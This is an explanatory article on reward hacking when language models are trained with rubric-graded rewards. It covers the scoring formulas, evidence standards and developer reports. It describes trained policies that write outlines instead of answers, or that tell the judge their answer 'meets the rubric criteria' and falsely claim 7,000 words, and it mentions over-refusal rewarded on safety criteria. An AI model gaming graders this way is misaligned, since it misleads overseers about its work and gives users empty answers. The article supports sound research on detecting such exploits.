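# Documented and hypothesised exploits in reinforcement learning with rubric rewards

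## How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards trains language models on questions whose answers no program can check. For each question, a person or another language model writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and the faults it should avoid. A grading model marks answers against the rubric, and training makes answers with high marks more likely. Developers have applied the method to medicine, science, instruction following and writing. Its known weakness is that a model can learn to raise its marks without answering any better, because the marks are only a proxy for quality.

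The *policy* is the language model being trained. A *rubric* is the list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a *checklist* is a rubric of yes/no questions. The *judge* is the language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion; many papers call it the "verifier" or "grader". The *training judge* is the judge whose verdicts supply the reward during training.

Rubrics can provide a reward for tasks that a script cannot check. In mathematics and programming, a script can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, but nobody can write such a script for advice to a patient. One substitute is a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of answers which people have ranked. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they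 need large numbers of comparisons. A rubric at least puts the standard in writing, where a reader can inspect it line by line. The automatic check used in mathematics is a special case of a rubric, with the single criterion "matches the known answer". The drawback of rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

### From verdicts to a score

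At the start of each training step, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used 16 answers per prompt, as did Gunjal's group. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and returns "met" or "not met" for each criterion. The policy receives only the prompt, so anything it learns about the rubric comes through the scores.

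Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their judges to mark a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them. Items after "such as" or "including" are examples, and the answer needs to include only one. Negative criteria describe faults, and the judge marks them as met when the fault is present, so "not met" is the good result on a criterion such as "is overly verbose". Some developers allow half marks. For example, the judge in *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for research questions that require web search, gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

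A formula then combines the verdicts. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The reward that Mahmoud and colleagues use is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every fault it avoids. This total is divided by the sum of all absolute weights to give a score between 0 and 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a common variant, which subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive weights alone. The difference is small, but under the formula above an empty answer can score more than zero because it commits few faults.

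Weighted sums of this kind are still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). They allow an answer that fails an important criterion to make up the loss by meeting several minor ones.

### From scores to an update

Most of these training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the sampled answers as its yardstick. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

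$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

its distance above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. In full, the update works on tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

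$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

and training adjusts the policy to increase the average of this quantity, taken first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to the token, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when it wrote the answer. The clip removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction. The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model, usually its own starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much drift costs: Shao's group used 0.04, Mahmoud's 0.01, and some rubric runs leave the penalty out.

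Two features of GRPO affect how a policy learns to game a rubric. First, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so if an answer scores above its group's average because of one good sentence, training reinforces its padding too. Second, the advantage depends only on how the answers sampled for a prompt score relative to each other. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that if all the sampled answers score the same, their advantages are zero and the policy learns little or nothing from that prompt. Training can therefore strengthen a way of earning undeserved marks only if at least one sampled answer uses it and scores above the group's average.

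### One overall score instead

A judge can also read the whole rubric and return a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues call this *implicit aggregation*, in contrast to the *explicit aggregation* of a weighted sum. Their judge receives the criteria with importance labels and rates the answer from 1 to 10, and the developers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the scale runs from 1 to 5, and the reward draws on the probability the judge assigns to each rating, so a judge that splits its probability between 3 and 4 yields a number between them. The distinction doesn't depend on the number of calls to the judge. Mahmoud's judges also read the entire rubric in one call, but they return a separate verdict on each line.

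With an overall rating, developers don't have to set weights, and the judge can fail an answer for a single omission. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that an overall rating can also work better where completeness matters, because separate checks make it harder to notice what the answer as a whole lacks. But when an answer gets 8 out of 10, there is no record of which criteria earned the credit, so a second judge has no individual verdicts to dispute.

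### A worked example

A question in the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies the base deficit by his body weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, whose absolute weights add up to 23.

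The first of two invented answers is short. It gives the formula and its result, lists the patient's weight and blood values, and recommends 150 mEq over four hours, but it does not write out the multiplication or explain why the dose is so much lower than 780. The second, longer answer sets out the calculation step by step, interprets the base deficit, discusses the patient's values and warns at length about overcorrection. It concludes that the doctor should start with a cautiously reduced dose, without giving the amount.

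| Criterion | Weight | Terse answer | Long answer, correct judge | Long answer, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Writes out the calculation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
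| Fault: no warning about overcorrection if only the full amount is given | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Points out of 23** | | **14** | **18** | **23** |
| **Reward** | | **0.61** | **0.78** | **1.00** |

The last criterion is awkwardly worded. The terse answer contains no warning, but it does not recommend the full 780 mEq either, so it loses no credit if the criterion is read literally. A judge that read the criterion as requiring a warning would give the terse answer 13/23, or 0.57, and the ranking of the answers would not change.

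### Proxy reward, exploit, rubric gap and judge error

The bottom row shows the *proxy reward*, the score that training maximises as a stand-in for the answer's quality. The patient's doctor asked how much bicarbonate to give, and the long answer scores higher even though only the terse one states the amount.

An *exploit* is a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without providing the quality that the reward is meant to measure. Here, the policy leaves out the decision and writes explanation that satisfies the smaller criteria. An exploit need not be intentional. A policy that has never seen the rubric can learn this style because such answers scored higher than the rest of their group.

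A *rubric gap* exists where the rubric omits or underweights something that matters, so that even a correct judge rewards a worse answer. In this example, the rubric includes the dose but underweights it, at 5 points out of 23. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics that an answer without an essential item is invalid, but the same instructions capped the weight of any item at 5, so the weighted sum deducts only 22 per cent for a missing dose. For the terse answer to win, the dose would need a weight above 9, more than a third of the new total. The long answer would also win under the coarser weights that Gunjal's group used in their own training runs (1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls), scoring 0.81 against at most 0.68 for the terse one.

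The lenient judge also makes a mistake. It accepts "a cautiously reduced dose" as meeting the criterion that calls for about 150 mEq. Crediting a criterion that the answer does not meet is called *judge error*.

The two faults act differently on training, which becomes clear once a third answer joins the group. Suppose that this one is complete: it has all the explanation and the dose, and earns 23 points. With the correct judge the group scores 14, 18 and 23, and GRPO assigns advantages of about −1.18, −0.09 and +1.27. Training reinforces the complete answer and very slightly discourages the long answer without a dose. With the lenient judge the scores are 14, 23 and 23, and the advantages −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. Training now reinforces the long answer exactly as much as the complete one, and the policy has no reason left to commit to a number. If the policy never produces the complete answer,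 however, the correct judge is no help. In a group of two terse and two long answers the long ones get an advantage of +1 and the terse ones −1, whichever judge does the marking, because the division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. (Dr. GRPO, a variant that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses, skips that division, and there the lenient judge's extra points would make the push stronger.)

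Mahmoud and colleagues make the same distinction, calling judge error "verifier failure" and the rubric gap "rubric-design limitations", and they test for each separately. To find judge error, they give the same answers and rubric to *reference judges*, stronger models that play no part in training, and count the criteria that the training judge credited but the reference judges reject. Reference judges can also be wrong, so their verdicts are better evidence but not ground truth. To find a rubric gap, they ask strong judges which answer is better overall, without giving them the rubric. In the bicarbonate case, a reference judge would catch the lenient verdict on the dose and lower the long answer's score from 1.00 to 0.78, which is still higher than the score of the answer that the doctor could use.

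## What it takes to call an exploit documented

The two bicarbonate answers are invented, so they show only how an exploit could be rewarded. To show that a real policy learned to leave out the dose, a researcher needs evidence from a training run. In some published studies, researchers follow a behaviour through a run and check it against other judges, while in others they attack a judge that no policy is training against.

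### Four tests

A full demonstration has to pass four tests:

1. *Presence*: the behaviour appears in the policy's own answers.
2. *Growth*: it becomes more frequent as training proceeds.
3. *Payoff*: the training judge scores answers with the behaviour above comparable answers without it.
4. *Rejection*: an independent standard finds that the extra score does not reflect a better answer.

If the exploit never appears in the policy's own outputs, the finding is only about the judge. A judge may approve a single punctuation mark as an answer, but a policy that never writes such an answer cannot learn to rely on it.

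Unless someone has checked that a behaviour became more common during training, it may have been there from the start. Many language models already praise the user's question before any rubric training. To check, researchers need to compare answers to the same prompts from the start and end of the run.

A behaviour can also spread without raising the reward. GRPO averages each answer's contribution over its tokens, so a long bad answer is penalised less per token than a short one, and answers may lengthen even if length doesn't affect the judge's scores. To test whether a behaviour raises the reward, researchers can compare answers within a group, or edit the behaviour out and score the answer again. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty training rewards, describes such an edit for a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning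 steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43 per cent of its reward gain vanished.

A behaviour that becomes more frequent and earns more reward during training is an exploit only if it is also rejected, because ordinary learning produces the same increases. For example, a policy that starts to state doses correctly will do so more often and earn more reward for it.

### Grades of evidence

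An exploit is *measured in training* if researchers quantified its growth during a run against an independent standard. This is the only grade that can pass all four tests with an unmodified judge. Such a measurement shows that a particular set-up produced the exploit, and to what extent, but not how often that set-up would produce it again. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did the same, with one exception, in *Rubric Dropout*, which tests a method of randomly omitting criteria from the judge's score during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, along with the variation between repeated runs.

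An exploit is *reported from training* if developers say they saw it in a run but give no measured rate. Such a report is good evidence that the problem can arise in a real project without anyone planting it. It doesn't show how common the behaviour became or how much of the reward came from it. Conspicuous failures are also more likely to be reported, because a developer will notice self-praise in answers sooner than a slow loss of accuracy.

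An exploit is *induced in training* if researchers planted a weakness in the judge and a policy then learned to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise. Their result shows that training can find and amplify a weakness of that kind and size, but not whether ordinary judges have it. Such evidence shows cause and effect more clearly than a developer's report does, but it is further from practice.

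A *fixed-judge attack* is an input that fools a judge while no policy is training against it. It shows that the judge makes a certain error and how reliably the input triggers it. The same success rate cannot be assumed in training. It could be lower, because the policy may never write the input, or higher, because the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one, though this comparison was also made outside reinforcement learning.

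An exploit is *argued only* if someone has given a reason to expect it but nobody has observed it in the setting concerned. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe "criterion bleeding", in which a policy satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, such as by refusing legitimate requests to score well on safety. They draw on work with other kinds of reward, so for rubric training this is an argument by analogy. They also grade how settled general claims are, using three levels: established findings, syntheses of the literature and open hypotheses. They list "Goodhart-style over-optimization", the tendency of a proxy to become less reliable when optimised hard, as an established finding, but that does not mean that anyone has measured a given exploit under a rubric.

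We grade individual claims rather than whole papers, because a single paper may contain a measurement of one exploit, a passing report of another and speculation about a cause.

### Hard cases

Suppose that a policy's answers grow from 300 to 900 words over a run, and that within each group the judge gives the longer ones higher scores. This shows that the behaviour is present, that it grew during training and that the reward favours it. It doesn't show that the behaviour is an exploit, because readers may want the additional detail. The first 200 extra words may also be useful and the rest padding. A fair check would be to shorten answers from late in the run and compare the two versions against an independent standard. If the short version is as good by that standard but the training judge scores it lower, the removed text was earning undeserved credit. Without that comparison, the finding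 is only that the reward favours a change of style.

A judge's errors may also predate training. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, their weaker training judge, grade answers from an untrained policy. Going by the majority vote of their reference judges, it wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of all criteria in medicine and 19.8 per cent in science. If a judge makes the same errors after training, the policy has learned nothing from them, even if they inflate its score. Gupta and Joshi describe such a case in programming, where faulty tests raised the training reward but the amount of false credit did not grow over 800 steps.

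To set standing errors aside, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at new credit. For each criterion in their evaluation set, let $N$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and let $U$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject it. With weights $w$,

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}.$$

This removes the judge's persistent errors but not its intermittent ones. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted criteria and an unchanging policy always meets 50 of them. The judge always credits those 50, and at each checkpoint it independently credits each of the others with probability 0.2. On average it newly credits 8 criteria per checkpoint (50 × 0.8 × 0.2), all wrongly, so the exploitation rate is 100 per cent even though the policy hasn't changed. In a policy that is improving, the rate can rise as genuine gains run out,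 because the same 8 errors then make up a larger share of the new credit. The rate is best read alongside the reward curves, which Mahmoud and colleagues also plot, because intermittent errors of this kind can't make the training reward climb while the reference judges' score stays level.

In another case, a developer trains a policy against one judge, then uses the same judge and the same kind of rubric to score it on fresh questions. The score doubles, and no gap appears between training and evaluation. None could have appeared, because the evaluation repeats every error the policy may have learned to trigger. The run is therefore not evidence for or against an exploit. If the developer saved the answers, another judge can easily score them later.

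An exploit found in preference tuning on fixed pairs of answers can pass all four tests, but it should not count as measured in online reinforcement learning. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer can sample pairs of answers, have a judge score them against a checklist, and label the better-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the others. Shan and Shao list RLCF, a method that learns from checklist feedback, under DPO. If the judge gives higher scores to self-praise, the preferred answers will contain more of it, and the tuned model may learn to praise itself. This is a real exploit of the judge, and it shows that a judge's errors can pass into a model. But with fixed pairs, the judge never scores what the model writes once tuning has begun, so the model cannot try more extreme self-praise and get a higher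 score for it. Repeatedly generating new pairs from the tuned model brings the process closer to the online case.

Exploits of a planted weakness are the easiest to verify, but they are also the hardest to generalise from. Wang and colleagues know what the defect is, when it adds reward and which answers use it. In their main experiments the bonus was 0.5, the same as the clean score a task had to exceed to count as completed. A natural bias may be smaller or less consistent. The policy may also never exploit a planted weakness, as happened in two of their eight settings.

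### Definitions of reward hacking

Researchers call most of these findings "reward hacking", but their definitions differ. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it most broadly, as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain a reward, whether or not true performance falls. "Exploit" similarly covers behaviour that earns undeserved credit, even in a run that improves the policy overall.

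Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe the phenomenon as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal definition concerns a pair of reward functions and a set of policies. Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

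$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi')<V_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A proxy reward is hackable only if it and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count. For example, suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward gives one point for each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which earns more true reward. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided that the robot either always or never cleans a given room. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, it never ranks two such policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

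That safety disappears once policies can be random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only one day in ten, averages 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Language models sample their answers at random, so almost any rubric reward is hackable in principle under this definition. Showing that an exploit occurred still requires a training run.

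Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as something that happens over time. They write the judge's score as

$$\text{score}=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Hacking occurs while the average of $B$ rises and the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ falls or stays flat. Since nobody can observe true quality, the experiments substitute the score of a "clean" judge without the planted bonus. To date the start of hacking, Wang and colleagues require both a gap between the rewarded score and the clean score and a visible shortcut among high-scoring answers. The gap says nothing about quality by itself. By construction it equals the size of the bonus times the share of answers that collect it, so a separate look at the clean score has to establish whether the answers got worse.

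Yang and colleagues define reward hacking as a policy learning to cater to the training judge, so that it earns high scores from that judge but shows a large gap between those scores and a stronger "gold" judge's scores on unfamiliar test questions. Both judges grade the same answers every 20 training steps. Although the definition refers to a large gap, Yang and colleagues do not interpret the gap's size, because one judge may simply be more generous, and instead rely on whether the two judges' scores diverge over training.

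A short calculation shows how far that argument reaches. Suppose that the policy's answers meet a share $q$ of the criteria, and that a judge credits a fraction $a$ of the unmet criteria and misses a fraction $b$ of the met ones. The average score is then

$$a+(1-a-b)\,q,$$

a relation that Gupta and Joshi give for any reward that is either 0 or 1. As long as $a$ and $b$ stay fixed and add up to less than 1, the score moves in the same direction as $q$. Two such judges can't move in opposite directions, so if the training score rises while the gold score falls, at least one judge's error rates must have changed along with the answers. The training judge is the likelier one, since the policy was learning from its verdicts, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could have shifted instead. A gap that widens while both curves rise is weaker evidence. A strict gold judge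 that misses 30 per cent of met criteria gains only 0.7 points for every point of real improvement, and an error-free training judge would pull away from it without any exploit.

Which findings count therefore depends on the definition:

| What happens while the training reward rises | *AI Finds A Way* | Skalse and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality also rises, but an unintended behaviour earns part of the reward | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
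| Quality stays flat | Yes, if the behaviour is unintended | No, a tie | Yes, if bias grows | Yes |
| Quality falls, and a better judge with the same rubric sees it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality falls in a way that the rubric omits | Yes | Yes | In principle, but the clean judge misses it | No, both judges use the same rubric |

In the column for Skalse and colleagues, "yes" means that the run produced two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. The answer can depend on which two checkpoints a researcher compares. If quality rises from 20 to 31 and then falls to 28 while the training reward climbs throughout, the last policy is worse than the middle one but better than the first, so a researcher who compares the first with the last would find only improvement.

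### The independent standard is usually another language model

Developers use a judge because no answer key exists, so anyone checking the judge has no answer key either. Human experts could mark the answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues evaluate 300 prompts at each checkpoint with about 26 criteria per prompt, which means nearly 8,000 verdicts each time. Stronger models can also do the marking, but the gold judge of Yang and colleagues costs about 20 times as much as their training judge, so they use it only for periodic checks. Language models are used for such checks even in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), GPT-4o served as the "oracle", scoring answers to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint.

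Such judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The three reference judges of Mahmoud and colleagues scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against human graders in medicine and science on macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that weights "met" and "not met" equally. Human graders agree with each other to a similar degree on similar benchmarks.

The judges' independence is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues chose models from three companies and count a credit as wrong only if all three reject it, which guards against the quirks of any one model. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that together they are worth only about two independent votes. If the reference judges share a weakness with the training judge, an exploit of it will look like real improvement. Gupta and Joshi describe one such failure, in which policies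 trained against judges that reason before scoring produced answers that also fooled the gold judge. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, serves as both the clean judge and the judge that detects the planted feature. This is adequate for tracking the planted bonus, but the "clean" score still includes any natural bias of that model.

Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count an exploit only when all three judges reject the answer. The rates could still be too high if the judges are too strict in the same way and reject good answers together. Documenting a rubric gap requires a standard that is independent of both the rubric and the training judge.

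## What developers report from their own training runs

Developers who train on rubrics sometimes mention that their policies gamed the judge, usually while explaining a precaution they took afterwards. Four such accounts concern ordinary training, in which nobody planted a weakness in the judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), based on work at Apple, introduced RLCF, the checklist method that Shan and Shao list under DPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, describes training a model to write and converse in a less mechanical style. The other two papers come from Meta and share two authors, so they are not fully independent. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers complicated instructions, and *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers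 health and science questions.

| Source | Policy | Judge | Training | Behaviour seen | Rate given | Remedy | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Qwen2.5-7B models | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | DPO on fixed pairs | Overviews of an answer in place of the answer | None | One requirement added to every checklist | Reported, from preference tuning |
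| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | "Critic models" | Reinforcement learning in stages | Rapid exploitation of particular criteria | None | A rubric that penalises known exploits | Reported from training |
| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick, prompted or fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Statements that the answer meets all requirements | None | A fine-tuned judge and two added criteria | Reported from training |
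| Wang, Shi and colleagues, first run | Qwen2.5 model | Qwen3-32B | Imitation, then a variant of GRPO | Claims of correctness or rubric compliance | 75.2% of answers flagged | A different preparation for reinforcement learning | Measured in training |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues, second run | Qwen2.5 model | Qwen3-32B | Imitation, then a variant of GRPO | Outlines in place of answers | 42.6% of answers flagged | The same | Measured in training |

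### Outlines in place of answers

In RLCF, a language model writes the checklists. It reads an instruction and several answers of varying quality, lists the ways an answer could fail, turns these into yes/no questions, and weights each question from 0 to 100 by importance. The policy then writes two answers to each instruction. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist question, and the developers average 25 ratings to reduce noise. If a short program can answer a question, such as whether a text contains a certain letter three times, they also average in the program's result. The answer with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair.

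*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports in one sentence that, in early experiments, models tuned this way sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer, "suggesting reward hacking". An overview can satisfy a checklist by naming every required item without supplying any of them. Whether the judge or the checklist is at fault depends on how the questions are worded. If a question asks whether the text covers the causes of a war, the line "Causes: economic and political" arguably qualifies, and the checklist has a gap. If the question asks whether the text explains the causes, a judge that credits the same line makes an error.

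Because the pairs were fixed, the models must either have learned the habit from the preferred answers or have exaggerated a milder preference in the pairs. The choice of pairs may have contributed. The developers kept only the 40 per cent of pairs in which the two answers differed most on at least one question. This removed near-ties, but it also kept any pair in which an overview badly misled the judge on a single question.

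Wang, Shi and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in online reinforcement learning. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the policy to imitate complete answers that a larger teacher model had written with the rubric in view. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the policy increasingly wrote instructions for answering the question. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications but did neither itself, and the judge gave the response 30 points out of 30.

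Wang, Shi and colleagues counted such answers by flagging any with at least five bullet points that open with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 of reinforcement learning, this rule flagged 42.6 per cent of answers. They then had the same judge model grade again, this time requiring evidence that the requested content was present, and the mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362. They warn that a flagged answer is not necessarily an exploit. Sound practical advice also comes as a list of instructions, so the regrading is a better guide than this rough count.

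The Apple and Meta cases differ in their data, judge and training algorithm, so a quirk of one pipeline probably doesn't explain both. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also cites Sun and colleagues, who encountered a similar problem in 2023 with reward models that take written instructions. Outlining is therefore the best-replicated behaviour among these accounts, although only one of them includes a figure for it.

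### Claims addressed to the judge

A policy can also claim that its answer is complete. In the early runs of He and colleagues, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave them undeservedly high rewards. An answer in their setup receives a reward of 1 if the judge marks every criterion as met, and 0 otherwise. This can make a persuasive remark more valuable than it would be under a weighted sum. If an answer meets nine of ten criteria and a sentence of self-praise persuades the judge to pass the tenth, the reward rises by 0.1 under a weighted sum with equal weights, but from 0 to 1 under the all-or-nothing rule. However, if the answer fails several criteria and the remark sways the judge on only some of them, the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0.

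He and colleagues don't say how many answers contained such remarks or at which step they appeared. Wang, Shi and colleagues report figures for a very similar behaviour in their first run. They gave the teacher the rubric and told it to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric, points or scoring. The policy imitated the teacher's answers and then trained on RubricHub Science, a set of nearly 29,000 scientific and technical questions with weighted criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, returned a list of true or false verdicts without explanations.

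One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states, when particles must keep a minimum distance from each other. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy's answer stated that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The policy also wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long. The judge gave the answer full marks, even though its context window of 8,192 tokens was too small for 7,000 words of ordinary English. A differently prepared policy answered the same question with explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

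To measure how common this had become, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched the answers for phrases that refer to the rubric or vouch for the answer's correctness, structure or length. They had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged answers again, now with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. Unflagged answers kept their original scores.

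The comparison run used a different preparation, on-policy distillation, in which the policy generates its own answer. At each token, a teacher model that is given the rubric assigns a probability to each possible next token. The policy learns to match those probabilities and never copies a whole answer from the teacher.

| Preparation and behaviour counted | Step | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
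|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher told to maximise its score; claims | 600 | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation; claims | 600 | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Imitation of a teacher without that instruction; outlines | 896 | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

The top row covers 4,096 answers, of which the search flagged 3,082. Only flagged answers could lose points, and they lost an average of 0.57 out of 1. Almost all of the loss came from the new instructions, which alone lowered the mean score to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it by the remaining 0.018. The model that awarded the credit could therefore withhold much of it when its instructions specified what to look for, so much of the weakness lay in how the developers had asked for the verdicts.

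### When all eight answers get full credit

At step 600 of the first run, in 41.2 per cent of prompt groups, all eight answers received full rubric credit. Equal scores give every answer an advantage of zero, so in those groups the rubric no longer favours a real derivation over a claim to have made one. Length penalties and other terms outside the rubric may still separate the answers, but none of them depends on whether an answer contains the derivation.

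These groups no longer push the policy to exaggerate, but they don't push it back toward real answers either. The exploit persists on those prompts unless training on other prompts happens to remove it. This looks the same as success on a reward curve, because a policy that answered every question perfectly would also produce groups of eight full scores.

In the original scores, the run with few claims reached 0.894, against 0.830 under the same judge for the run with many. Gaming the judge was therefore not the best way to raise the proxy reward, even though the judge was easy to fool. A plausible reason is that the policy had found a method that immediately earned high rewards on many prompts, and once every response in a group used that method, the rubric score could no longer steer the policy away from it. Wang, Shi and colleagues also found less variety in the outputs of fine-tuned policies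 than in those of distilled ones, but they measured this on health questions and caution that it doesn't by itself explain the difference in results.

### How firm the measurements are

The first run meets the tests of presence and growth, because Wang, Shi and colleagues tracked the flagged phrases in the policy's own answers during training. The evidence for payoff and rejection comes mainly from the regrading, which is only partly independent because Qwen3-32B both gave the rewards and regraded the answers. The regrading misses any error the model makes under both sets of instructions. It also misses any exploit that avoids the listed phrases, because answers without those phrases were never regraded. Both problems would make 0.404 too high. The requirement for a quotation could make it too low, by denying credit to a sound answer whose support is spread over several paragraphs.

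The distilled run is a weak control for that strictness. Only 1.7 per cent of its answers were flagged, so its mean score could hardly have dropped by more than 0.017 however harsh the regrading was. It dropped by 0.005, or about 0.3 per flagged answer, which is roughly half the loss per flagged answer in the other run. Measuring how much the new instructions lower an ordinary answer's score would require regrading the unflagged answers.

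In a separate test, Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade every answer to 500 held-out RubricHub questions, using a prompt that warns against shortcuts and asks for quotations. The fine-tuned policies scored 0.682 at 3 billion parameters and 0.815 at 7 billion, while the distilled ones scored 0.735 and 0.829. The distilled policies still lead, but by far less than the gap between 0.404 and 0.889. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and possibly different checkpoints. The GPT-4o-mini prompt is more cautious, since under it the judge withdraws credit only when highly confident that a shortcut has replaced content. The results are compatible, but they make it unwise to treat 0.404 as the true quality of the answers. The rise in claims is well documented, but the measured loss of quality depends heavily on which judge regrades the answers and how.

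The cause is even less certain. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that a teacher told to maximise its score may have slipped claims of compliance into otherwise good answers. The policy would then have learned both, and reinforcement learning would have amplified whichever part the judge over-rewarded. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since it can only strengthen a behaviour that occurs in some sampled answer. It is also consistent with the second run, where the teacher had no such instruction and the policy drifted into outlines instead. But the flag rates cover only these two ways of preparing a policy. Wang, Shi and colleagues also trained policies with no preparation but give no flag rate for them, so their figures don't show how often plain rubric training leads to such claims.

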